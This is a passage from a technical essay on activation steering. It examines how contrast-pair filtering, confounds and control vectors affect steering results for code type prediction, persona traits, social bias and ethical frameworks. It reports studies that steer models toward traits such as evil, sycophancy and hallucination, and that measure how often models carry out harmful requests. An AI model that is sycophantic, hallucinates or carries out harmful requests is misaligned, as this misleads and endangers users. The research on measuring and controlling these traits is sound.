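Suppose the model attempts each of the 400 arithmetic problems twice, once with checking and once without, and succeeds at the same rates as before (95% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones with checking, 85% and 20% without). The researcher wants positive examples that the model checked and solved, and negative examples that it neither checked nor solved. If the two attempts at a problem succeed or fail independently within each level of difficulty, the expected numbers are:

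| Examples kept | Easy | Hard | Share easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pairs | 28.5 | 64 | 31% |
| Positives, filtered separately | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| Negatives, filtered separately | 30 | 160 | 16% |

In the whole pairs, 69% of the problems are hard. But both attempts in a pair are at the same problem, so the gap in easiness is still zero. The excess of hard problems matters only if checking adds something different on hard problems than on easy ones. The direction would then mostly describe checking on hard problems.

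Separate filtering reintroduces a difference in difficulty. The gap in easiness is 0.55, nearly as large as the 0.625 from sorting by success alone. But the gap in checking rises from 0.156 to 1. If the easiness and checking vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the direction's cosine with the checking vector therefore rises from 0.24 to 0.88.

Without a filter, the model solves 67.5% of the checked attempts and 52.5% of the unchecked ones, a gap of 0.15. Both filters also widen this gap to 1, so any other differences between good and bad attempts at the same problem contribute as much to the direction as checking does. If those differences add up to one more perpendicular vector of the same length, the direction's cosine with checking is 0.71 for whole pairs and 0.66 for separate filtering, compared with 0.99 for unfiltered pairs.

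A filter is still useful for removing "checked" attempts in which the model ignored the instruction to check. The researcher could filter on whether the model checked, regardless of whether it got the answer right.

Even when a whole pair passes the filter, checking may not have caused the difference in outcome. If the model solved 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones whether or not it checked, about 60 of the 400 pairs would still pass by chance.

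### Programs edited until the model fails

*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024), an early study of code models, filtered whole pairs. It studied type prediction in Python and TypeScript, using the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of StarCoderBase, a code model from 2023. In these languages, a programmer can state what type of value a variable holds, such as text or a whole number, or leave the type out. The model's task is to fill in a missing type.

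They began with real programs for which the model predicted the type correctly. They then made small edits that don't change what a program does:

- renaming a variable everywhere it occurs, for example from `x` to `tmp`
- renaming a type, for example from `Point` to `Type0`
- deleting the stated type of some other variable.

They applied the edits one after another until the model's prediction was wrong. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` alone made the smaller model predict `Repository`, a type it had made up, instead of `dict`. The original program became the positive example and the edited one the negative example. If no edit changed the prediction, they discarded the program, so the pairs come only from programs where the model's prediction was correct but the edits could change it.

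Lucchetti and Guha averaged the differences between the two activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes the type. They allowed each type to be the right answer in at most 25 pairs. They then added the vector at five neighbouring layers and tested it on edited versions of other programs. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions that steering corrected in Python:

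| Kind of edit | 1B, steered | 1B, random vector | 7B, steered | 7B, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed types | 90 | 10 | 84 | 7 |
| Deleted types | 48 | 20 | 49 | 11 |
| Renamed variables | 24 | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| All three | 36 | 16 | 50 | 10 |

The filter also applied to the test programs, so the model got every one wrong before steering. Accuracy therefore started at zero, and any disturbance could only raise it. Random vectors corrected 4% to 31% of the predictions across both languages. The result for renamed types is far above that level, but the result for renamed variables in the smaller model is only 7 points above it. Without any initially correct predictions, the test also couldn't measure how many the vector would spoil.

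Unlike in the contradiction task, the right answer varied from program to program, so pushing the model towards one word couldn't have corrected 90% of the predictions.

### Whether the vector undoes the edits

Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the model has a sound mechanism for predicting types, which the vector activates when unusual code fails to. But the positive examples were all unedited programs that the model got right, and the negative examples were all edited programs that it got wrong, so the vector could represent ordinary-looking code. The vector is the same for every program, so it couldn't restore a particular name such as `config`, but it could offset some general effect of strange names. For instance, renaming types may make the model more likely to copy the invented names, and a vector that reduced this tendency might help the model predict the right type.

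Their main evidence for a general mechanism is that the vectors transfer between languages. On Python programs with renamed types, a vector built from TypeScript corrected 85% of the predictions, close to the 90% for Python's own vector. On TypeScript programs with renamed types, the Python vector corrected 77% and TypeScript's own vector 75%. Transfer was weaker when the programs had all three kinds of edit. The other language's vector then corrected 27% in Python, compared with 36% for Python's own, and 34% in TypeScript, compared with 51% for TypeScript's own. This is good evidence that the vectors don't depend on the syntax of one language, but it doesn't rule out that they respond to strange names, since the researchers made the same kinds of edit in both languages.

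A vector that offset the edits would also pass the other three checks. The vectors worked about as well on new programs as on those used to build them, and about as well for rare types as for common ones. Training the smaller model directly on Python programs with renamed types gave roughly the same accuracy as steering. These results do make memorised programs and a bias towards common types unlikely explanations.

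Lucchetti and Guha (2025) published an expanded version under the same title, with five models from four families. Steering in the middle layers corrected 50% to 60% of predictions on TypeScript programs with all kinds of edits. Showing the model two examples of edited programs in the prompt almost always helped less than steering.

Steering also worked less well where more of the "wrong" predictions passed the type checker, the program that tests whether the types in a piece of code are consistent (correlation −0.69). Most of these predictions were vague types such as `any`, which permits every kind of value, so the outcome label counted some valid answers as failures. A vector that fully reversed the edits should have restored the precise type here too, which counts a little against reversal as an explanation. But no fixed vector could replace the information in a deleted type, so the vector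 may still partly reverse the edits.

According to the expanded version, most of the models had seen the original programs in training and had probably never seen code like the edited programs. So familiarity also changes in every pair.

Testing a vector built from renamed types on programs with deleted types would help separate these explanations, but Lucchetti and Guha tested each vector only on its own kind of edit. A crossed design would help more. It would add edited programs that the model still gets right and unedited programs that it gets wrong. Their procedure already produces the first group. If a model still gets a program right after three edits and fails after the fourth, the three-edit version belongs in that group. Comparing it with the four-edit version would leave a difference of one edit instead of four.

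Edits that don't change a program's behaviour still lower the accuracy of somewhat newer models. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) asked models whether statements about a program's results were true. After such edits, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 76.5% to 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 94.6% to 85.3% for Qwen2.5-14B. They recovered much of the loss by making the models attend more to the lines that determine the result, which they found by analysing the program. This method needs no contrast set, so it can't pick up a difference between edited and unedited code, but it does give the model extra information about which lines matter.

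Guha has since used the difference of means for a question that doesn't involve correctness. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) built vectors to steer a model toward one programming language or software library over another. In three open models, the vectors often worked even when the prompt asked for the opposite choice.

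### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the vectors could predict and control the personality changes that appear when a model is trained further on a narrow set of bad examples.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method, which they adapted to models without chat training:

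1. Write instructions that call for the trait and opposed instructions that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. Their 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction gave 100 responses for each persona.
3. Have another model score each response from 0 to 100 for the intended persona and for coherence, and discard those that score too low on either.
4. Average the activations over the words of each remaining response, then take the difference of means between the two sides.

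One of the questions is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. An evil answer is to take the money and return the wallet empty.

The filter checks whether the response shows the trait, not whether it is correct, so it doesn't bring success into the direction. This is similar to asking whether the model really checked its arithmetic. Moskvoretskii and colleagues consider the filter necessary, particularly early in training, when a model often fails to produce coherent text or the requested persona.

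Filtering can still leave the two sides with a different mix of questions. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) clearly filtered the two sides separately. They generated 400 responses per trait pair, kept the responses that scored above 50 under positive instructions and below 50 under negative ones, and then averaged each side. *Persona Matters* (2026) also filters individual responses, with a minimum score of 50 for both the trait and coherence. *Persona Matters* and the study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't specify whether rejecting a response also removes its partner, but the procedure they describe is closer to separate filtering than to keeping whole pairs.

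For example, suppose half the questions are about crime. A model told to be evil complies on only 30% of the crime questions but 90% of the others, and all its responses to the opposed instruction pass the filter. Crime questions then make up 25% of the positive examples and 50% of the negative ones, so the "evil" direction would partly point away from crime as a topic. Discarding the whole pair whenever either response fails the filter would prevent this.

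*The Assistant Axis* (2026) comes closer to that. It uses the same kind of opposed instructions for 240 traits, but keeps a trait only if enough pairs of instructions produce scores at least 50 points apart. This filter selects traits by comparing the two sides of a pair, and doesn't remove responses from one side alone.

In an extreme case, one side has no examples. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, refused to write any positive examples when the instruction contained the word "evil", so they took a vector from a further-trained version of the model instead. That vector also produced the trait in the original model, though its reasoning still contained some refusals.

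The direction also depends on which kinds of the trait the model happens to write. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil responses by motive and found that few involved wounded pride or harm in the name of an ideal, so their vector may represent those kinds of evil poorly. But the direction doesn't depend much on the format of the text. A vector built from stories raised the evil score of dialogues by 25.5 points, while one built from dialogues raised it by 18.8.

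Filtering the responses cannot remove the instruction to play a part, which is present in every positive example. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares persona vectors with features found by a network similar to a sparse autoencoder. A feature for dramatic, philosophical prose was among the ten closest to the evil vector and the ten closest to the hallucination vector. This could be a sign of role-play, but the overlap was small, since no feature had a cosine above 0.38 with any persona vector. Running the same responses through the model without the instructions would show how much of each vector comes from the instructions.

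### Effects on other traits

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested vectors from the original procedure on three models. They added a vector while training a model on examples of the same trait, then removed it. The idea is that the model has less need to learn a trait that the vector already supplies. They varied the strength from 0 to 3 and measured both the trait and the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark that the model carried out:

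| Model | Harmful requests carried out, no steering | Harmful requests carried out, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The hallucination vector changed refusal much more than hallucination. Most of the change in refusal came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% in every model. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects on safety, and the direction of those effects varied by benchmark.

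This is weaker evidence that the hallucination vector contains refusal. Training on the hallucination examples seems to have made the models much less safe, and the vector may have limited that damage by reducing how much the models learned from them. Tang and colleagues did not test a random vector of the same length, which might have had the same effect. The hallucination score was also close to its maximum, so even a large change in the models' tendency to hallucinate may barely have affected it.

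*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) measures effects between traits more directly, with vectors built by a different method. It tests five vectors for traits of how an AI agent works, and none had its largest effect on its own trait. The vectors for persistence and for judging risk changed their own measures by 0.52 and 0.40 standard deviations, but both changed the measure of autonomy by 1.29. The vectors still had different effects on behavior, as the autonomy vector made the model run more code, while the tool-use vector mostly made it search the web.

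*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) tests whether such side effects can be prevented by making the vectors perpendicular, which means subtracting from each vector the part that lies along the others. It uses vectors for the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness, in Llama and Mistral models with 8 billion parameters. Steering one trait still changed the others, and the vectors sometimes became weaker. In *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design*, vectors for the Big Five were already almost perpendicular, while those for a less systematic list of traits overlapped more. Removing the overlap made almost no difference to behaviour.

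Steering with one trait vector can have side effects on another trait's score even when the two vectors have a low cosine similarity. Later layers may respond to the added vector in ways that also change the second trait, or a judge may rate a more outgoing response as friendlier.

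## Social bias and ethical frameworks, where concept pairs carry something else

Researchers can find a side effect like the hallucination vector's effect on refusal by running a separate test. A side effect is harder to notice when it improves the score for the trait they meant to change. In one 2026 study, a direction built from stereotype pairs lowered a bias score partly by making the model choose "unknown" more often. In another study, a vector for one ethical framework had almost the same effect as a vector for the rival framework.

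### The "unknown" option

The bias score comes from *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which Yu and colleagues also used. It contains 58,492 questions about social stereotypes, generated from 325 templates. In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. The options are the girl, the boy and an answer such as "not known", which is correct because the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A longer version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, which makes the girl the correct answer. Other versions swap the roles. Each context also comes with the opposite question, here who is good at maths, to distinguish a stereotype from a tendency to answer "the girl" to either question.

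Let $c$ be the share of ambiguous questions on which the model names a person, and $f$ the share of those answers that fit the stereotype. The bias score for ambiguous questions is

$$s = c\,(2f - 1) .$$

Suppose the model names a person in 90 of 100 cases and 60 of those answers fit the stereotype. The score is 0.9 × (2 × 0.667 − 1) = 0.30. If the model then answers "not known" in half of those 90 cases, and 30 of the remaining 45 answers fit the stereotype, the score falls to 0.15, although two-thirds of the answers that name a person still fit the stereotype.

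Parrish and colleagues included $c$ deliberately, because a biased answer does more harm the more often the model gives it. Declining is also the right response to an ambiguous question, but it is a mistake when the context gives the answer. The bias score for answerable questions is just $2f - 1$, which leaves out "unknown" answers, so only accuracy on those questions reveals the mistake. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which proposes a different way to reduce bias, reports accuracy on both kinds of question to check that its method doesn't simply force "unknown". The problem may also affect comparisons between models, since Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, found across 30 models that instruction tuning mainly makes models decline.

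### How the stereotype direction was made

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, started from a finding by Buttigieg and colleagues that bias directions can capture confidence and make a model decline. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B. After each question they added an option they had labelled either "stereotype" or "anti-stereotype", and recorded the activation at the answer in layer 18. They subtracted the anti-stereotype activation from the stereotype activation and averaged the differences over half the templates. Both options name a person, so the contrast set doesn't compare answering with declining.

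According to their appendix, the set doesn't really compare stereotyped with unstereotyped answers either. One question asks who probably has an okay memory, and the options include "My grandma" and "My son". Li and colleagues label "My grandma" as the stereotype option because older people are the stereotyped group, but the stereotyped answer to this question is "My son". The difference for question $i$ is therefore

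$$d_i = a_{\text{group}} + q_i\, a_{\text{fit}} ,$$

where $a_{\text{group}}$ is the vector for naming someone from the stereotyped group and $a_{\text{fit}}$ is the vector for an answer that fits the stereotype. $q_i$ is +1 for questions such as "Who was forgetful?" and −1 for their opposites. BBQ pairs every question with its opposite, so $a_{\text{fit}}$ should cancel and leave a direction for which group the answer names.

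The published figures support this reading. On ambiguous age questions, the unsteered model's bias score of 0.344 means 68% of the answers naming a person fitted the stereotype. The "stereotype rate" for the same questions implies only 53%, which makes sense if it counts how often the model named the older person. Such a count can't measure bias, because a model that always followed the stereotype would name the older person half the time.

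The intervention also differs from ordinary steering. With $\hat d$ for the direction scaled to length 1, it replaces each activation by

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d .$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. At $\alpha = 8$ it reverses that part and makes it seven times as large. Reversing $\hat d$ does not change the result, so the intervention has no fixed direction towards or away from the stereotyped group.

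### The results at strength 8

Li and colleagues tested the direction on the other half of the templates, along with a redesigned direction. These are averages over 11 categories of bias:

| Measure | No steering | Contrast direction | Redesigned direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of "unknown" answers | – | +0.0705 | −0.0049 |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 0.4828 | 0.4581 | 0.4932 |
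| Change in preference between the two people | – | −0.0040 | −0.0160 |

The contrast direction made the model choose "unknown" more often and answer fewer of the answerable questions correctly. In a separate test on six categories, the model switched to "unknown" on 312 of 1,500 answerable questions (20.8%), where "unknown" is always wrong. Of these errors, 290 came from the questions on religion and gender identity, so the overall rate does not represent most of the six categories.

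The religion questions also show that the bias score can fall while the model's lean towards the stereotype grows. In a test with one fixed setting, the score for ambiguous religion questions fell from 0.075 to 0.072, while the share of answers that named a person fell from 84.5% to 48.5%. Dividing the score by this share gives the lean towards the stereotype, $2f - 1$, which rose from 0.089 to 0.148.

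But declining doesn't explain most of the improvement in the other categories. The score for ambiguous questions fell in all 11, by 0.143 on average. If the model had declined as often as it did but kept its original lean, the average fall would have been about 0.04, or 30% of the total. Across 99 settings for which Li and colleagues had the relevant figures, declining accounted for a median of 4% of the change in the stereotype rate, and for more than half of the change in 17% of the settings.

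They describe the contrast direction as largely a direction for confidence, but their geometric evidence suggests otherwise. The main text reports a cosine of 0.997 to 0.999 between the contrast direction and an estimated direction for declining. An appendix gives the same figures as the cosine between the contrast direction before and after they removed its declining part. The appendix must be right, since they also report that this removal had no effect. The contrast and declining directions were therefore almost perpendicular, with a cosine of at most 0.08.

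The extra "unknown" answers may instead come from how strong the steering was. With a direction built from the age questions, strength 8 raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 11.6 to 101.3. On the question about memory, steering made all three options less likely, and "Can't be determined" ranked first because it fell the least, although its score rose on average. When Li and colleagues simply added the vector on the age questions, the stereotype rate fell by 0.026, and declining to answer accounted for only 0.001 of that.

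Random directions had almost no effect, but this may not rule out general damage here as it normally would. The size of this intervention depends on how much of the activation already lies along the direction, so a random direction of the same length may disturb the model much less.

### A direction from gradients

Li and colleagues built the redesigned direction from gradients instead of comparing activations. They computed the gradient of each option's score, the direction in which a small change to the activation raises that score fastest. They subtracted the average gradient for the stereotype option from the average for the anti-stereotype option. They then removed the part that lay along the gradient for "unknown", so that a small step wouldn't change that option's score.

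The contrast direction had an average cosine of −0.016 with this preference direction, about what you would expect from two random vectors with 3,584 dimensions. It was therefore a poor guide to what changes the choice between the two people. That choice still doesn't measure bias, because the gradients use the same labels, which mark "My grandma" as the stereotype option whatever the question asks.

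The redesigned direction changed the share of "unknown" answers one-fourteenth as much as the contrast direction did. It also changed preference less in a typical category, by about 0.03 compared with 0.10. Its average effect on preference was still four times as large, because the contrast direction raised preference in some categories and lowered it in others, and these changes cancelled in the average.

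Removing the gradient for "unknown" seems not to have mattered, since the share of "unknown" answers on the age questions fell by 0.009 with or without this step. A gentler intervention may explain much of the improvement, as perplexity rose only to 12.8. The contrast direction at strength 2 is a fairer comparison, with a perplexity of 14.6 and a rise of 0.016 in the share of "unknown" answers.

In Llama-3.2-3B the confound was small to begin with. The share of "unknown" answers rose by at most 0.03 in five of six categories, and the bias score on answerable questions fell in all six. Li and colleagues call this a genuine change of preference, but the score ended further from zero in five categories, so the change did not reduce bias. In one category, a slight lean towards the stereotype (0.093) became a stronger lean against it (−0.313). The redesigned direction did not help here, and the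 average change in preference went from −0.050 to +0.012.

Declining can lower a bias score only if the benchmark offers an option that works as a way to decline. StereoSet's third option is instead an unrelated sentence, and steering hardly changed how often the models preferred it.

### Testing a vector against its rival

An "unknown" option makes one unintended effect easy to count. Ethical frameworks have no such option, so Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, measured the unintended effect with a second vector. They studied Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. A Kantian judges an act by the rule behind it, while an act utilitarian judges it by how much it adds to people's welfare. In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and could either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence.

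They built a vector for each framework from pairs of prompts about the same situation. One prompt asked for a decision and a short explanation, and the other also named and defined the framework. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 20 and averaged the differences, much as in the recipe for persona vectors. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every steered response for both frameworks, giving 0 to 2 points each for the standard used, its application to the case and its support for the conclusion. Merely naming a framework earned no points. They divided the total by 6 to get a score from 0 to 1.

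The competing-target test asks whether the Kantian vector $v_K$ raises the Kantian score $Y_K$ more than the utilitarian vector $v_U$ does. Each vector's effect on this score has a general part $G$, which comes from asking for any ethical framework, and a part $F$ that is specific to the framework. Both vectors start from the same unsteered score, which cancels, so the difference is

$$Y_K(v_K) - Y_K(v_U) = \left[F_K(v_K) - F_K(v_U)\right] + \left[G_K(v_K) - G_K(v_U)\right] .$$

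If the general effects are equal, the second bracket is zero and only the specific effects remain. Xu and Sun call this the equal-bias condition. Suppose both vectors raise the Kantian score by 0.20 through general talk of principles, and the Kantian vector adds another 0.05 through its specific effect. The Kantian vector then raises the score by 0.05 more than the utilitarian vector does. A random vector doesn't steer toward any framework, so the Kantian vector would beat it by 0.25, of which 0.20 would come from the general talk of principles.

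The general effects may not be equal. If the Kantian vector carries a general effect of 0.25 and the utilitarian vector one of 0.15, the Kantian vector's advantage rises from 0.05 to 0.15. The utilitarian vector's advantage on its own score falls by the same amount, from 0.05 to −0.05, if both scores are equally sensitive to the general effect. The average of the two advantages is still 0.05, which is why Xu and Sun report the average. With $\lambda$ for the strength of each vector's general effect and $\gamma$ for each score's sensitivity to it, the error left in the average is

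$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda_K - \lambda_U)(\gamma_K - \gamma_U) .$$

This is zero if either the strengths or the sensitivities match. The average also counts any reduction a vector causes in the rival framework's score, which seems reasonable when the two frameworks compete for the same answer.

### Interchangeable vectors

Xu and Sun considered an average advantage of 1/12 (0.083), or half a point on the rubric, large enough to be useful. The table gives the results on 32 new situations. The prompting column gives the same average when they named and defined the framework in the prompt instead of steering:

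| Model | Prompting | Steering | Upper bound for steering | Identical responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

The prompts separated the frameworks almost completely, but the vectors barely separated them. The last column shows how often the two vectors produced identical text. The upper bounds are all well below 0.083, so the test was precise enough to rule out a useful difference at this strength.

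However, the vectors were only a sixth to a half as long as the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, and in Qwen many steered responses matched the unsteered one. When the vectors were as long as that difference, the average advantage was still only 0.02 to 0.03, though in two models the estimates were too uncertain to exclude 0.083. At twice that length, the advantage reached 0.14 in OLMo, but the text had deteriorated too much to meet the researchers' limits on quality. Both vectors lowered the utilitarian score in that case, and the Kantian vector lowered it more.

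### Why the vectors did not separate

The scoring could be too coarse to detect a small difference in reasoning. A second scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, led to the same conclusions, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first scorer's at only 0.22 to 0.34. Scores may also have little room to rise. In the cheating example, OLMo's unsteered response already scored 0.83 for both frameworks, so the Kantian instruction separated the two scores mainly by reducing the utilitarian one to 0. No scorer is needed when the two responses in a pair are identical, but only a minority of pairs are.

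The results for tone are better evidence that the scoring isn't the main problem. Xu and Sun built optimistic and pessimistic vectors in the same way, by comparison with a neutral prompt, and scored the responses with a similar rubric. At twice their natural length, these vectors had average advantages of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.28 in the three models, so a vector built this way can pass the test.

A different scoring method would have hidden the problem. *Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) steers models between the same two frameworks and measures success by which framework the response names or by the probability the model assigns to each name. It also chooses which units of the network to suppress by how closely each matches the output vector for a framework's name. Steering could score well on this measure of success by making the model prefer the word "utilitarian" without changing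 its reasoning.

Poor matching explains much of what the framework vectors share. Every framework prompt asks for a particular ethical framework, while the neutral prompt asks for none. Pairing can't cancel the request for a framework, because that request changes in every pair. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, so the part that distinguishes them makes up only 5% to 8% of their squared length. The part they share was closer to a request for an unnamed ethical framework than to an unrelated paragraph of the same length. The tone vectors shared much less, with cosines of 0.2 to 0.5.

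Subtracting the utilitarian activations directly from the Kantian ones removes the request they share. At its natural length, the resulting vector recovered about a tenth of the separation that prompting achieved, no more than a random vector as long as the original framework vectors did. Lengthening it raised this to between a quarter and four tenths before the text deteriorated too much, compared with at most an eighth for random vectors. Better matching therefore helps, but the vector still doesn't reproduce most of the effect of prompting.

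Even a crossed design can leave a difference in wording. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked whether actions were acceptable in the light of a rule or of their consequences, with a balance of acceptable and unacceptable actions for both kinds of question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the direction for the kind of question correlated at 0.90 with that label and only 0.03 with the verdict. But each kind of question had its own stock phrases. On 32 newly worded questions, the probe classified 59% correctly, compared with 75% for a simple keyword detector. Steering along the direction made "acceptable" more likely in all four groups, but without another vector for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of that effect came from the kind of reasoning.

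The frameworks are probably distinct concepts in the model, since the same models applied whichever framework the prompt named. The vectors also differ by more than chance. The difference between frameworks accounted for 4% to 6% of the vectors' squared length, compared with about 0.2% in all but the most extreme shuffles of the labels.

Other studies also find moral concepts that are distinct but overlap. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes for six moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty, on a small OLMo model. The probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, against 0.013 for comparable non-moral concepts. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that ethical frameworks have distinguishable directions in 13 models, but one framework's direction can often replace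 another's in steering.

Probes alone are weaker evidence of distinct concepts. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) found that their probes' predictions often changed when they reworded a scenario. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or B but didn't improve its ethical judgements.

In a further experiment, Xu and Sun processed the neutral prompt but replaced the activations at its last token, in every layer, with those from the Kantian or utilitarian prompt. The model's first word was then as likely as under the full instruction, but the rest of the response showed at most 2% of the separation that prompting achieved. This suggests that the distinction is mostly in the instruction's earlier tokens, which attention heads can draw on throughout the response and which were still neutral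 here. A vector taken from the last token therefore misses most of what makes an answer Kantian or utilitarian, however well the researcher matches the pairs.

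## Tests of specificity and what each rules out

A rival framework's vector is a stricter comparison than a random vector because it contains the same general request for ethical reasoning. In the language of causal inference, Xu and Sun call it a negative-control exposure: it shares the suspected source of error with the vector under test, but not the supposed cause. Other comparisons exclude other explanations for a steering effect:

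| Comparison | Explanation it can exclude | Explanation that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | Any change of that size would have the same effect | A correlate of the trait causes the effect |
| Vector from shuffled labels | Ordinary variation among the examples is enough, whatever the labels | A correlate of the real labels causes the effect |
| Random vector that disrupts unrelated text equally | The steering vector just disturbs the model more | A correlate of the trait causes the effect |
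| Vector for a rival concept | Something common to both concepts' examples causes the effect | Another difference between the two sets of examples causes it |
| Tasks the model already does well | The vector pushes every question towards one answer | The push is too weak to change confident answers |
| Constant added to an answer's logit | The vector only makes certain words more likely | The vector changes a judgement, but not the one in its name |
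| Examples from an unrelated domain | The effect depends on one domain's wording or subject | A correlate present in both domains causes the effect |

### Why correlates survive

Luo and colleagues describe random vectors as the standard control for attributing an effect to a concept. But neither random vectors nor shuffled labels can separate a trait from its correlates. For weak steering, the change in a score $s$ is roughly the dot product of the added vector with the score's gradient, $\nabla s$. Inserting the weighted sum from earlier gives

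$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\, v \cdot \nabla s = \alpha \sum_j \left(\bar z_j^{P} - \bar z_j^{N}\right) a_j \cdot \nabla s .$$

Every feature with a gap contributes to the change. In the arithmetic example, the gap was 0.156 for checking and 0.625 for easiness. If a unit of each raises accuracy by the same amount, easiness provides 80% of the gain. Shuffling the labels makes the expected gap zero for both features, and a random vector has almost no component along either. The real vector therefore beats both controls by the full gain, even though checking provides only a fifth of it.

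Hiramatsu and colleagues show that a single steering direction can contain several correlated features. They compared medical research questions with general instructions and split the resulting direction in Qwen2.5-7B into components. One produced text about treatments, another text about diseases, and another references to research studies. Any of these components could make a "medicine" vector outperform a random one.

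Gao and colleagues found that steering followed the answer letter instead of the social judgement, even after they subtracted the effect of random vectors. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a similar failure with vectors for simple word tasks. In Qwen, the vector for the intended task had an effect of 0.544 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.175 for a random vector of the same length, but three non-random comparison vectors had effects of 0.612 to 0.665. In Llama, the intended vector scored 0.824 and no comparison vector exceeded 0.085, so the same test can give different results in different models.

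### 109 steering vectors against three controls

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied three of these controls to contrastive activation addition for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, in four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj used validation questions to choose the layer where steering worked best. He then chose the strength with the largest effect that kept the estimated loss on three general tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He fixed these settings before testing on new questions. The selection produced 109 distinct operating points, each a combination of model, behaviour, layer and non-zero strength.

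The score is the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, out of two options. On new questions, steering moved the score in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). The average on the validation questions was almost the same, at 0.125, so the choice of settings had not inflated it much.

At each operating point, Raj compared the steering vector with 20 random vectors of the same length and 20 vectors from shuffled labels. He also used random vectors matched for disruption, since two vectors of equal length can disturb a model very unequally. The measure of disruption is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $p(t)$ for the unsteered probability of token $t$ and $p_v(t)$ for the steered one,

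$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{p_v(t)} .$$

It is zero if steering changes nothing, and about 0.22 if two equally likely tokens become 80% and 20% likely. Raj adjusted the strength of each random vector until its average KL divergence on 48 questions about the other six behaviours was within 10% of the real vector's. This succeeded for 94.7% of the vectors he tried. The last column of the table counts the points where the real vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls:

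| Control | Average gain | Points where the real vector exceeded the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Random, same length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Random, same disruption | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they look. A shuffled vector is as likely to point away from the behaviour as towards it, so the average would be close to zero even if every shuffled vector had a large effect. Raj also steered towards and away from each behaviour. If disturbing the model in any direction made corrigible answers more likely, that would count as a gain when steering towards corrigibility and as a loss when steering away, and the two would largely cancel.

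The counts avoid this problem because they compare vectors at the same operating point. The real vectors still do better by this measure, but less decisively. In Llama 3.1, the real vector exceeded the shuffled ones at only 53% of the points. Raj treats these percentiles as descriptive because 20 vectors are too few to estimate a percentile precisely.

Luo and colleagues compared an anti-sycophancy direction in Qwen3-14B with 320 random and 320 shuffled vectors, all matched for disruption. The random vectors had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. Luo and colleagues applied all of them with the same sign, so a general drift could not cancel out as it could in Raj's average. No random vector had as large an effect as the real vector, but four shuffled vectors had a larger one. Those four each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 with the real vector.

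In the same experiment, vectors whose cosine similarity to the real vector was only about 0.3 still had 73% of its effect, so many different directions can produce most of a steering effect. Raj cautions that an effect can be specific to the learned direction without that direction being a unique mechanistic representation of the behaviour.

Raj's tests on free text give a better idea of whether the vectors deserve their names. Another model graded 276 sets of three responses on a scale from 0 to 4:

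| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
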